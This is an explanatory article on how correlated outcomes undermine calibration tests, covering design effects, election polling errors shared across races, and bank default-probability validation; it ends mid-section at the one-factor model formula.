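# Calibration testing when evaluation items fail together

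## What does a calibration test measure, and why does it need independent outcomes?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of many days is calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of them. Weather models, banks' credit models and AI systems also assign probabilities to events, and people who act on those probabilities want to know whether to trust them. A calibration test is a statistical test of whether the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is larger than chance would produce.

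The usual tests calculate what chance would produce by assuming that outcomes are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other failure more likely. Evaluations often break that assumption. An item is one scored unit, such as a question, prompt, task or forecast. Items tend to fail together when they share a template or a grader, much as election forecasts miss together when the polls share an error. Chance alone then produces much larger gaps than the tests allow for.

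### The reliability diagram

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster states, the event happens in 100·p percent of the cases given that probability. The definition applies to groups of cases, so a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast is calibrated. An event with a stated probability of 0.7 either happens or does not, so the forecast is off by 0.3 or 0.7 however good it is. In an example from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), a classifier that attaches a confidence of 0.7 to ten answers and gets seven of them right is perfectly calibrated on that set.

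Now take a forecaster who predicts failures and only ever states one of three values, for 100 items each.

| Stated chance of failure | Items | Expected failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 41 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 68 |

A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. Here the points for 10% and 40% are near it. The point for 80% is at 68%, well below the diagonal, because the forecaster expected more failures than occurred.

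Most models state a different probability for almost every item, and then the analyst has to sort similar values into bins before there is any frequency to plot. The choice of bins matters more than one would like. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew the diagram for one set of daily rain forecasts at Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three drastically different pictures. (Expected calibration error, the usual summary number in machine learning, averages the gaps over bins and has the same weakness.)

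A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If half of all items fail, a forecaster who gives every item a 50% chance of failing is calibrated overall but doesn't help anyone tell which items will fail.

### Three tests and their formulas

A calibration test helps judge whether a gap such as 68 failures against an expected 80 reflects a fault in the forecasts or chance. The test assumes that every stated probability is right, which is the null hypothesis, and calculates the probability of a gap at least this large under that assumption. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 leads to rejecting the null hypothesis.

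The rest of this section uses one worked example. A forecaster gives each of 500 items a 10% chance of failure, and 65 of them fail, which is 13%. With a single stated probability q and n independent items, the number of failures has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q). Here the mean is 50 and the variance 45, so the standard deviation is 6.7, and the test statistic is

z = (65 − 50) / √45 ≈ 2.24.

A calibrated forecaster's count would fall more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The p-value is about 0.025, so the test rejects the forecaster. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) describes the version bank supervisors use to test the default probabilities that banks assign to borrowers. This version uses the binomial distribution of the count directly, and it is one-sided because supervisors worry mainly about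 forecasts that are too low.

A forecaster who states several values needs a joint test. Twenty separate tests at the 5% level would reject at least one of twenty correct probabilities about 64% of the time, if the tests were independent. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic avoids this by adding the groups up. With nᵢ items in group i, a stated probability qᵢ and dᵢ observed failures, it is

H = Σ (nᵢqᵢ − dᵢ)² / (nᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

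Each term is the square of a z like the one above. If all k stated probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent, H approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. The forecaster with three stated values has terms of 0.44, 0.04 and 9.00. Their sum, 9.49, exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.81, and nearly all of it comes from the group at 80%. The 500-item example has only one group, so H is the square of 2.24, or 5.0.

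Grouping has a cost when the stated probabilities differ from item to item, because the analyst must replace them with a group average, and this can distort the variance in the denominator. Spiegelhalter's test works on the individual items instead. It builds on the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting: the average of (y − p)² over all items, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, above all with how predictable the events were in the first place, and *Weighted Brier Score* makes the point that researchers who equate it with calibration are mistaken. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) traces Spiegelhalter's test to a simple decomposition, which for a single item reads

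(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p).

One can check it by putting in y = 1 and y = 0. The term p(1 − p) is the penalty that a calibrated forecaster incurs on average simply because the outcome is uncertain. The other term averages zero if the stated probability is right, so it carries the evidence about calibration. Spiegelhalter's statistic adds it up over the items and divides by its standard deviation:

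Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √( Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ).

If the null hypothesis holds and outcomes are independent, Z is approximately standard normal. The forecaster with three stated values has a Brier score of 0.193, compared with an expected score of 0.163 under calibration, which gives Z = 2.55. In the 500-item example, every pᵢ is 0.1, so the factor (1 − 2p) cancels and Z is again 2.24.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) explains that this factor makes the test most sensitive to stated probabilities near 0 or 1. The factor is zero at 0.5, so items with that stated probability contribute nothing. Above 0.5 it is negative, so errors in the same direction can cancel. Suppose that failures run five percentage points above the forecast among items with a stated 10%, and also among an equal number with a stated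 90%. The two contributions cancel and Z stays near zero, although every forecast is too low. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic avoids this cancellation by squaring each gap before adding. This may partly explain why, in an experiment that Lane reports, a deliberately decalibrated classifier got less significant p-values from Spiegelhalter's test than from Hosmer and Lemeshow's.

### Where independence enters

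Each of these tests divides a gap by a standard deviation, and each gets that standard deviation by adding up terms of the form p(1 − p), one per item. The full expression for the variance of a count has a second part:

Var(Σ yᵢ) = Σ Var(yᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ), with the last sum running over all pairs of items.

The covariance of two outcomes is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to go the same way. All three tests include the variances of the outcomes but leave out the covariances. With 500 items, there are 500 variances but 124,750 pairs, so even small covariances can add up to more than the variances. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test also needs the groups to be independent of each other, because otherwise the sum of squares doesn't follow the chi-square distribution. Tasche states the independence assumption for each of the three tests and says that it needs to be justified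 case by case.

A forecaster can be well calibrated even if her errors are not independent. In Cooke's Classical Model, a procedure used in the study of expert judgment, experts first answer questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each quantity, they state the values that they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values define four bins, and the analyst counts how often the truth landed in each bin and runs a calibration test on the counts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that calibration is a property of each question individually, but the chi-square threshold adds a requirement about all the questions jointly, one "that calibrated experts need not satisfy". He constructs an ideal expert who knows the true statistical model and reports exactly the right uncertainty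 for every quantity. Her errors are still correlated, because the quantities share causes that she could not observe.

A forecaster who gives each of ten neighbouring streets a 10% chance of rain may be exactly right about every street, even though on any given day it will rain on all of them or on none.

How much correlation remains in the forecast errors depends on what the forecaster knew. In credit, Tasche notes that if a bank's default probabilities reflect the current state of the economy, they already account for most of what makes borrowers default together, and it may be fair to treat what is left as independent. If the probabilities are averages over a whole business cycle, the outcomes can't be treated as independent, because a recession raises defaults across borrowers while the forecasts stay the same. Calleo similarly finds that better-informed experts have weaker correlation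 left in their errors. The correlation that matters for a calibration test is therefore the part that the stated probabilities don't account for. If the forecaster in the 500-item example had known which templates were hard, and had given their items 30% and the others 5%, much of the clustering could have moved from the errors into the forecasts.

### From pairs of items to the design effect

A cluster is a set of items that share a source, so that their outcomes tend to go the same way. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. For outcomes that are either failure or success, with failure rate p, it equals

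ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose the 500 items consist of 50 clusters of 10, perhaps ten variants each of 50 templates, and ρ is 0.2. Two items from the same cluster then both fail 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% for two independent items. If one item fails, the chance that another from its cluster also fails is 28%, although the failure rate over all items is still 10% and the forecaster is still calibrated.

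Equivalently, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses this definition for texts by the same author. If each cluster has its own failure rate, and these rates have a standard deviation s around the average p, then ρ = s²/(p(1 − p)). At a 10% average failure rate, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an s of about 13 percentage points. Many templates would then hardly ever fail, and a few would fail at least a third of the time.

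The variance of an average follows in a few lines. Within one cluster of m items there are m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances (every pair counted twice), each ρp(1 − p). The number of failures in the cluster therefore has variance

m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the clusters are independent of one another, the variances of C such clusters simply add. Dividing by n², where n = Cm is the total number of items, gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

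Var = (p(1 − p)/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the brackets is the variance that the ordinary tests use. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965 for surveys that sample whole households or districts at a time.

In the example the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The variance of the number of failures rises from 45 to 126, and the standard deviation from 6.7 to 11.2. The same 65 failures now give

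z = 15 / √126 ≈ 1.34,

with a p-value of about 0.18. What looked like clear evidence against the forecaster is an ordinary result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an average as precise as the one obtained. It is 500/2.8, or about 179.

An analyst who ignores the clusters still rejects calibration whenever the count is more than 1.96 of the old standard deviations from 50. That threshold is only 1.96/√2.8 = 1.17 true standard deviations from 50. A normal variable falls farther than that from its mean about 24% of the time, so the test rejects a calibrated forecaster almost one time in four instead of the intended one in twenty.

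A ρ of 0.2 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports on when language models name individual people in their answers, based on 120 prompts put to four models five times each. Answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers had the precision of about 407 independent ones.

Clusters are rarely equal in size, and large ones reduce the effective sample size more than small ones raise it, because the number of pairs within a cluster grows with the square of its size. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) adjusts for this by replacing m in the formula with Σmⱼ²/Σmⱼ, the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen item. If the 500 items came as 25 clusters of 2 and 25 clusters of 18, the average size would still be 10, but the adjusted size would be 16.4, the design effect 4.1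 and the effective sample size about 123 instead of 179.

The correlation must also be measured on the outcome being tested, because a dataset's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. Noonan used a language model to score the development questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and grouped the questions by paragraph. The raw scores had almost no correlation within paragraphs (−0.003), but when he recorded only whether each score fell above or below the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064. In another experiment, on a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations with a cutoff at the median and about 621 with a cutoff at the 95th percentile.

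Shared items can even help when estimating some quantities. If several models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all their scores, and this shared effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. In *Who Gets Named*, shared prompts made comparisons between models more precise for this reason, so applying a design effect would have corrected in the wrong direction. A calibration test doesn't get this benefit because it compares an average with a fixed number.

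### Why more items per cluster soon stop helping

The obvious remedy for an imprecise test is a bigger one, and with clustered items the cheap way to make it bigger is to write more variants of the templates that already exist. The formula shows how little this buys. The effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = Cm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = C / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the whole expression rises towards its upper limit, C/ρ. With 50 clusters and ρ = 0.2, that limit is 250. The table shows how the example changes as the clusters grow. Its last column gives a normal approximation to the share of calibrated forecasters that a nominal 5% test rejects if the analyst ignores the clusters.

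| Items per cluster | Items in total | Design effect | Effective sample size | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 | 500 | 2.8 | 179 | 24% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 20.8 | 240 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 200.8 | 249 | 89% |

Going from 500 items to 5,000 adds the equivalent of about 62 independent items. The next 45,000 add fewer than nine. Meanwhile the ordinary standard error keeps shrinking as if every item were new, so the test grows more confident and less reliable at the same time. If 13% of 5,000 items failed, the analyst who assumed independence would compute a z of 7.1, a result that one would normally regard as beyond dispute. The correct figure is 1.55. (Large samples bring on rejections for an unrelated reason as well. No real forecaster is exactly calibrated, so with enough truly independent data a test will always find some gap, as Lane notes. Those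 rejections are at least correct.)

The ceiling is lowest when everything belongs to one cluster, since C is then 1. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI answers, rearranges the formula to find how many judgments are needed for the precision of n₀ independent ones: n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ). With ρ = 0.2, it takes 16 judgments to match 4 independent ones and 196 to match 4.9, and no finite number can match 5.

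Medical statisticians met this limit in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that such a trial can be large enough only if the number of clusters in each arm exceeds ρ times the number of independent patients the arm would need. Their example is a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% probability would take 385 independent women per arm. In similar trials, ρ ranges from 0.005 to 0.07. If ρ is 0.005, the product is about 2, so 20 teams are more than enough. If ρ is 0.07, the product is 27, so 20 teams are too few, however many women each team includes. The smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would then be about 12 percentage points.

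Adding clusters raises the ceiling on the effective number of items in proportion to the number of clusters. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* states that a trial's ability to detect an effect has a maximum if only the size of the clusters can increase, but not if their number can. In the 500-item example, ten more templates with ten variants each would add about 36 effective items for 100 new ones, whereas the 4,500 extra variants of old templates added 62. In *Who Gets Named*, repeating the 120 prompts any number of times could not have produced more than 120/0.258, or about 465, effective answers.

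### Condemning the calibrated and trusting the miscalibrated

Correlation leads to two mistakes, which need different remedies. The first is to reject a calibrated forecaster because of a single shared miss. The 24% and 67% in the table are rates of this mistake. In Tasche's example, a bank expects 1% of 1,000 borrowers to default, and 19 do. If defaults are independent, the probability of 19 or more is 0.7%, and the supervisor concludes that the bank was too optimistic. If the borrowers' underlying financial condition has a correlation of 5%, the probability rises to 11.1%, which is too high to justify that conclusion. A correlation too small to notice in a table of results can invalidate a test if all the items share it. Here the correlation between defaults, the ρ of the formulas above, is only about 0.004, but all 1,000 borrowers form one cluster, so the design effect is still about 5.

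Calleo simulated panels of perfectly calibrated experts, varied how much the questions shared causes, and counted how often the standard test wrongly rejected an expert at the 5% level. With independent questions, the rate stayed between 3% and 6%. With fairly strong correlation, it was 10% for 10 questions, 26% for 30, 40% for 50 and 62% for 100. In the most correlated setting, it reached 68%, and 100 questions carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. All the experts on a panel are scored against the same true answers, so one surprising event can give them all poor scores at once, and agreement among those scores doesn't confirm that the experts are poor.

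If all the true values come out higher than an expert expected, she may be biased, or an unusual year may have raised them all. Calleo argues that an analyst with only one set of outcomes cannot fully separate the two explanations.

The opposite mistake is to trust a miscalibrated forecaster because the shared failure did not occur during the test. Suppose the true failure rate in the 500-item example is 15%, but the forecaster still predicts 10%. If the items were independent, the ordinary test would miss the error about 7% of the time. With 50 clusters and ρ = 0.2, it misses the error 19% of the time, because the observed rate varies more between runs and lands near 10% by chance more often. Corrected tests, which raise the threshold to allow for clustering, bring false rejections of calibrated forecasters back to 5%. But they also pass this miscalibrated forecaster 41% of the time, because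 179 effective items are too few to distinguish 10% from 15% reliably.

Calleo found the same loss. With 30 questions, a test that corrected exactly for correlation detected moderately biased experts 54% of the time when the questions were independent, 40% when they were mildly correlated and 26% when the correlation was stronger. The uncorrected test rejected more of these experts, but it would have made the extra rejections even if the experts had been calibrated.

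This mistake is worst when a failure is rare and affects every item. Suppose that the 500 items fail 10% of the time on an ordinary run, but that on one run in four a shared fault, such as a broken tool in the test environment, raises the rate to 30% for every item. The long-run failure rate is 15%, so a forecast of 10% is wrong. But on three runs out of four the fault is absent, about 10% of the items fail, and the forecast easily passes. The intraclass correlation is only 0.059, but all the items are in a single cluster, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 17. Even five million items from one ordinary run would only estimate the 10% rate more precisely, without providing any evidence of the fault.

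## What have election forecasts shown about errors shared across races?

Elections are useful for studying errors that many items share, because pollsters survey dozens of races in the same few weeks, every race ends with a known result, and the records go back decades. These records show how large the shared error typically is and how overconfident a forecast becomes when its author assumes that error is small.

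### Why polls miss in the same direction

Some of a poll's error comes from chance, because a different several hundred people would have answered a little differently. These errors go in both directions, so averaging many polls removes most of them. But Quanta Magazine (2016) explains that averaging works only if the polls' errors are independent. In 2016 almost all polls of swing states overstated Hillary Clinton's support, by two to six percent, and averaging them could not remove that error.

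Polls share errors because pollsters use similar methods. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) name several causes in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. Telephone polls all miss people without telephones. Most pollsters use similar rules to guess who will vote, so unexpected turnout makes their polls wrong together. They also make similar corrections for people who don't answer. A 2016 post on the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gives an idea of how much one such correction can matter. He and his colleagues adjusted a Florida poll for party registration and had Donald Trump ahead by one point, while other analysts of the same poll had Hillary Clinton ahead by one to four.

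Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured the shared part of polling error using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (the root mean square) was about 3.5 percentage points in the Republican share of the two-party vote, roughly twice what most stated margins of error imply. For 95% intervals calculated from random sampling alone, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the result) was 73% for Senate polls, 74% for governor polls and 88% for presidential polls.

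They then treated each poll as the true result, plus an error common to all polls of that race, plus an error of its own. The common error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. On simulated polls without any shared error, the same model found only about 0.2 points, so the method did not create the result. (These are errors in one party's share. The error in the margin between two candidates is twice as large, because a point lost by one is a point gained by the other.)

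If the common errors in Senate polls follow a normal curve, their average size of 2.1 points implies a standard deviation of 2.6. The total error was 3.7 points, so the common part makes up 2.6²/3.7², or about half, of the variance, which gives a rough intraclass correlation ρ near 0.5. With a single cluster, the effective sample size then can't exceed about two. The average of ten polls of a Senate race would have an error of about 2.8 points, compared with 1.2 if the polls' errors were independent, and the average of a hundred polls would still have an error of about 2.6.

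The shared error also extends beyond a single race. In the same state and year, the shared errors for two different offices had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50, depending on the pair of offices. The shared error is large in many years, but its direction changes, and over all the years the errors centred on zero. A forecaster therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed lean.

### Similar polls, different forecasts in 2016

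On the eve of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver ran, gave Trump a 29% chance of winning. Other models that *The New York Times* tracked gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. Silver pointed out that all of them used "basically the same data". According to Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016), one important difference was that FiveThirtyEight allowed for an overall bias affecting every state.

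The forecaster Sam Wang had given Clinton a 99% chance of winning. In a post-mortem on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, he wrote that he had set the shared error on election eve at less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. The two forecasts had very similar margins between the candidates.

A rough calculation shows how much that setting matters. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points and the shared error is normal with standard deviation σ. Her chance of winning is then Φ(2/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.8 the chance is 99%, and with σ = 4 it is 69%. The real models had more parts but were similarly sensitive to the shared error. On election night, in *Looking ahead*, Wang wrote that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five and that this accounted for his 99%. He later calculated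 on the Princeton Election Consortium site that an error of two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance.

Earlier in the campaign, Wang had used a shared error of three points. He reduced it as election day approached, which raised his estimate of Clinton's chances. This was partly reasonable, since voters have less time left to change their minds. But Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls a week before an election were hardly more accurate than polls a month before, which suggests that most of the late error doesn't come from voters changing their minds and won't go away with time.

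Gelman made a related mistake in his forecast with Pierre-Antoine Kremp. The forecast allowed for correlated errors between states, but when they updated it with tallies of early votes, they treated the errors in those tallies as independent. He admitted on his blog that this had pushed their probabilities wrongly close to 100%. He also suspected that the correlations they had assumed between states were too low.

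Critics of the forecasts can make the same error of treating states as independent. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where FiveThirtyEight had given him chances of 21.1%, 23% and 16.5%. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three. Chance's *Epic Fail?* calls that figure misleading as evidence against the forecaster, because FiveThirtyEight did not assume that the states were independent, and because the calculation picks out the three worst forecasts after the fact. If the three states always moved together, the chance of winning all three could be as high as 16.5%, or about 1 in 6.

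Trump's victory is strong evidence against the most confident forecasts but does little to distinguish among the rest. It was 29 times as probable under a forecast that gave him a 29% chance as under one that gave him 1%, but only about twice as probable as under one that gave him 15%. One election provides only one draw of the shared error, which isn't enough to show whether that error is typically three points or five.

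### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, Gelman and Morris checked their 2020 election forecast for *The Economist*, which gave a 95% interval for each state. If the errors were independent, about 2.5 of the 50 results should fall outside their intervals, and seven or more would be suspicious. The actual count looked acceptable, but they did not treat this as evidence of good calibration, because all 50 results would have fallen inside their intervals if Joe Biden had done a little better, and many would have fallen outside if he had done a little worse. They warned that with such correlated outcomes, "you can't expect to measure calibration as if they were 50 independent forecasts".

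The average prediction was off by about 2.5 points. Gelman and Morris thought that Republicans had been less willing to answer polls, even after the usual adjustments, and more likely to turn out. Their model allowed for such errors by widening its intervals, which protects coverage but doesn't move the forecast closer to the result. Some of the misses were in the same places as in 2016, so the two elections may not be fully independent tests.

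Before the election, Morris had checked the model against 2008, 2012 and 2016, and it had done worse. Gelman reported in *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, that nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside their 95% intervals and a couple were three or four standard deviations off.

The count alone doesn't show whether 15 misses is more than chance would explain. If the misses were independent, we would expect 7.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 15 would give a z of 2.8. But with 50 states per election, a correlation of only about 0.02 between misses in the same year would double the variance (the design effect again) and lower z to the edge of significance.

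Gelman argued that if one national error had caused the misses, the state forecasts in a given year should have missed in the same direction. Instead, some errors favoured Democrats and others Republicans. He therefore did not think that having only three elections excused the model, because the problem lay in the state-level errors, of which there were many more than three. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but an unusual year could also make errors larger in both directions, and then the misses would still cluster.

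Most of the problems were in lopsided states such as Hawaii and Wyoming, which the forecasters had not looked at closely because nobody doubted who would win them. Three of the 150 results were so extreme that, under the model, even one of them would occur only about once in 6,000 forecasts. An error distribution with heavier tails improved the coverage slightly. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the code had confused 90% and 95% intervals in places. Morris fixed the code and said he was fairly sure the published figures were unaffected, because they came from a different calculation.

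The correlation that a forecaster assumes between states also affects the intervals for single states. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain that if this correlation is set too low, state errors cancel in the national total, and the forecaster must widen every state's interval to keep the national one reasonable. For 50 equally weighted states, a national standard deviation of 3 points requires a standard deviation of 3.3 points in each state if the correlation is 0.8, but 4.7 if it is 0.4. Gelman and colleagues suspected that FiveThirtyEight had widened its state intervals for this reason in 2020, when its 95% interval for Biden's share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%.

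In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman later examined 40,000 election maps that FiveThirtyEight had simulated. The simulated results in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had a plausible correlation of 0.81, but those in Mississippi and Washington had a correlation of −0.42. In the maps where Trump won New Jersey, a heavily Democratic state, his chance of winning Alaska fell from 80% to 58%. Gelman thought it should rise, because Trump could win New Jersey only through a national swing or a large polling error. Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that the criticized choices were "more debatable than wrong".

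### How many elections would it take?

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how long one would have to wait to tell good forecasters from worse ones. They start with a forecaster who calls the winner in N states in each of T elections. Every call has the same probability of being right and the same variance σ². Any two calls in the same election have correlation ρ, and calls in different elections are independent. The variance of the forecaster's observed accuracy is then

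Var = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

This is the design-effect formula with elections as the clusters. Adding states reduces only the term that contains N, and reducing σ²ρ/T requires more elections.

For a forecaster who calls 90% of states correctly, σ² is 0.09. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error of the observed accuracy after one election with 50 states is 14 percentage points, compared with 4 if the states were independent. Scoring 3,000 counties instead, with the same ρ, reduces it only to 13.4, and Grimmer and colleagues expect county errors to be more strongly correlated than state errors. Scoring four elections with 50 states each reduces it to 7.

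The time needed to tell which of two forecasters is better also depends on how much their forecasts differ. Grimmer and colleagues imagine a forecaster who correctly gives the favourite an 89% chance in every election. She needs 7 elections to have a 95% probability of a better record than someone who always says 50%, and 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have the same probability against someone who always says 85%.

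For a more realistic comparison, they used FiveThirtyEight's simulated maps from 2020, which Gelman had examined. They assumed that this model was exactly right and drew up to 1,000 maps, treating each as a new election. They then scored the true model against four other forecasts. The table gives the number of elections it took for the range containing 95% of the simulated score differences to exclude zero.

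| Forecast compared with the true model | Brier score by state | Share of states called correctly | Absolute error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast from 2016 | 14 | 27 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 317 | more than 1,000 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 22 | 23 | 44 |

Even on the most favourable measure, the wait is 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years. The Brier score measures more than calibration, so these figures don't show how long a test of calibration alone would take.

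The simulation keeps the polls, the economy and every forecaster's probabilities the same in each election and varies only the outcome. In reality, forecasters change their models and voters change their habits, so it would take more elections to tell forecasters apart. If Gelman is right that the correlations in the simulated maps are too low, real states also provide less independent evidence than the simulated ones. State results are still informative, since in the table the Brier score by state separates every pair of forecasters in fewer elections than the error in electoral votes does.

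Gelman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ten past elections do not amount to 500 independent data points. They added that if ten independent events each had a forecast of 70%, any success rate from about 50% to 90% would be consistent with the forecasts. They also argued that counting wins discards information, because landslides are easy to call and calling a near-tie correctly is mostly luck, whereas the vote share is informative in both cases.

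Comparing vote shares instead of counting wins can considerably reduce the number of races needed to detect a bias. Suppose a forecaster's vote shares are always one standard deviation too favourable to one party. An analyst who compares vote shares needs about 8 independent races to have an 80% chance of detecting this. An analyst who counts only wins needs about 14 if every race was forecast as a tie, and many more if the races were lopsided. All the measures in the table depend on who won each state, so a comparison of vote shares might well need fewer elections.

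Vote shares don't remove the part of the variance that depends on the number of elections, though, because a national polling error moves all the shares together. Grimmer and colleagues also compared errors in the national vote share for forecasts based on polls and forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. The polls did better in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals did better in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, their errors averaged 0.9 and 1.0 points, respectively.

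Forecasters can also reject a model before any votes come in by looking for predictions that make no sense together, as Gelman did with New Jersey and Alaska. In the summer of 2020, he and his colleagues thought their forecast of a 99% chance that Biden would win the popular vote was too high. They found some bugs and raised the correlations between states, and the revised forecast was 98%. Grimmer and colleagues accept that such checks can eliminate implausible forecasts, but they don't accept that the checks can rank the plausible ones.

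### The polls of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the polls had Trump and Kamala Harris within four points of each other in seven swing states. If the races had been independent coin tosses, the chance of one candidate winning all seven would have been 1 in 64. Silver and Morris both warned before the election that a normal polling error could produce a sweep by either candidate. Trump won all seven. Gelman, who quotes these warnings on Statistical Modeling, puts the polling error at about 2 points. The journalist Marc Novicoff, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026), puts the average underestimate of Trump at about 3 points.

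The polls missed in the other direction in the midterm elections of November 2026. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. These are errors in the margin, so they correspond to less than 2 points of vote share. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss either way, independently of the other races, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 230 elections. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared polling averages with results in 27 races for senator and governor and also found that the averages generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

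The miss was large enough to put the wrong candidate ahead in some races. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that polling averages favoured the Republicans in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, but Democrats won both. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, he later compared five pollsters in six toss-up Senate races. Democrats won all six, and every polling miss of more than 5 points had understated their support.

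Morris blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote, especially those that relied most on past voting. In his own polls from September and October, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The sample seems to have included the right people, but the likely-voter filter removed too many of them. He notes that this check would not detect every kind of nonresponse, such as Trump voters who had switched sides and avoided surveys. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had proposed the use of a shared filter as one cause of shared errors. A forecaster who had learned from 2016, 2020 and 2024 to add a few points for Republicans would have made the 2026 forecast worse.

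In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, published within two days of the election, Morris compared forecasters' Brier scores for control of the House. His own site had given Democrats a 98% chance and came first, Silver's had given them 96% and came second, and the rest followed in order of confidence. With a single outcome, the best Brier score always goes to the forecaster who gave that outcome the highest probability. Morris acknowledges that small differences in modelling could have changed the order. He also reports that his forecast for control of Congress beat one betting market's in both chambers on all 95 days from August to the election. But all 95 daily forecasts for a chamber are scored against the same result, and a national polling error that overstates one party's chances in the House also overstates them in the Senate.

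## How can a calibration test allow for correlated outcomes?

Bank supervisors face much the same problem as election analysts, but they have to reach a verdict every year. A bank that uses its own credit model estimates each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year and groups borrowers with similar probabilities into rating grades. European guidelines require a calibration test for each grade (Kurth, Nendel and Streicher, 2023, *A hypothesis test for the long-term calibration in rating systems*). A grade may contain thousands of borrowers, but a recession hurts them all at once, so a year of defaults is more like one election night than thousands of separate trials.

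### A model with one shared factor

One remedy is to put the recession into the model. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, does this with the one-factor model, which also underlies the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. It is a shared-factor model, meaning that one unobserved variable pushes every outcome the same way. The financial condition of borrower i is

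Aᵢ = √r · X + √(1 − r) · ξᵢ.

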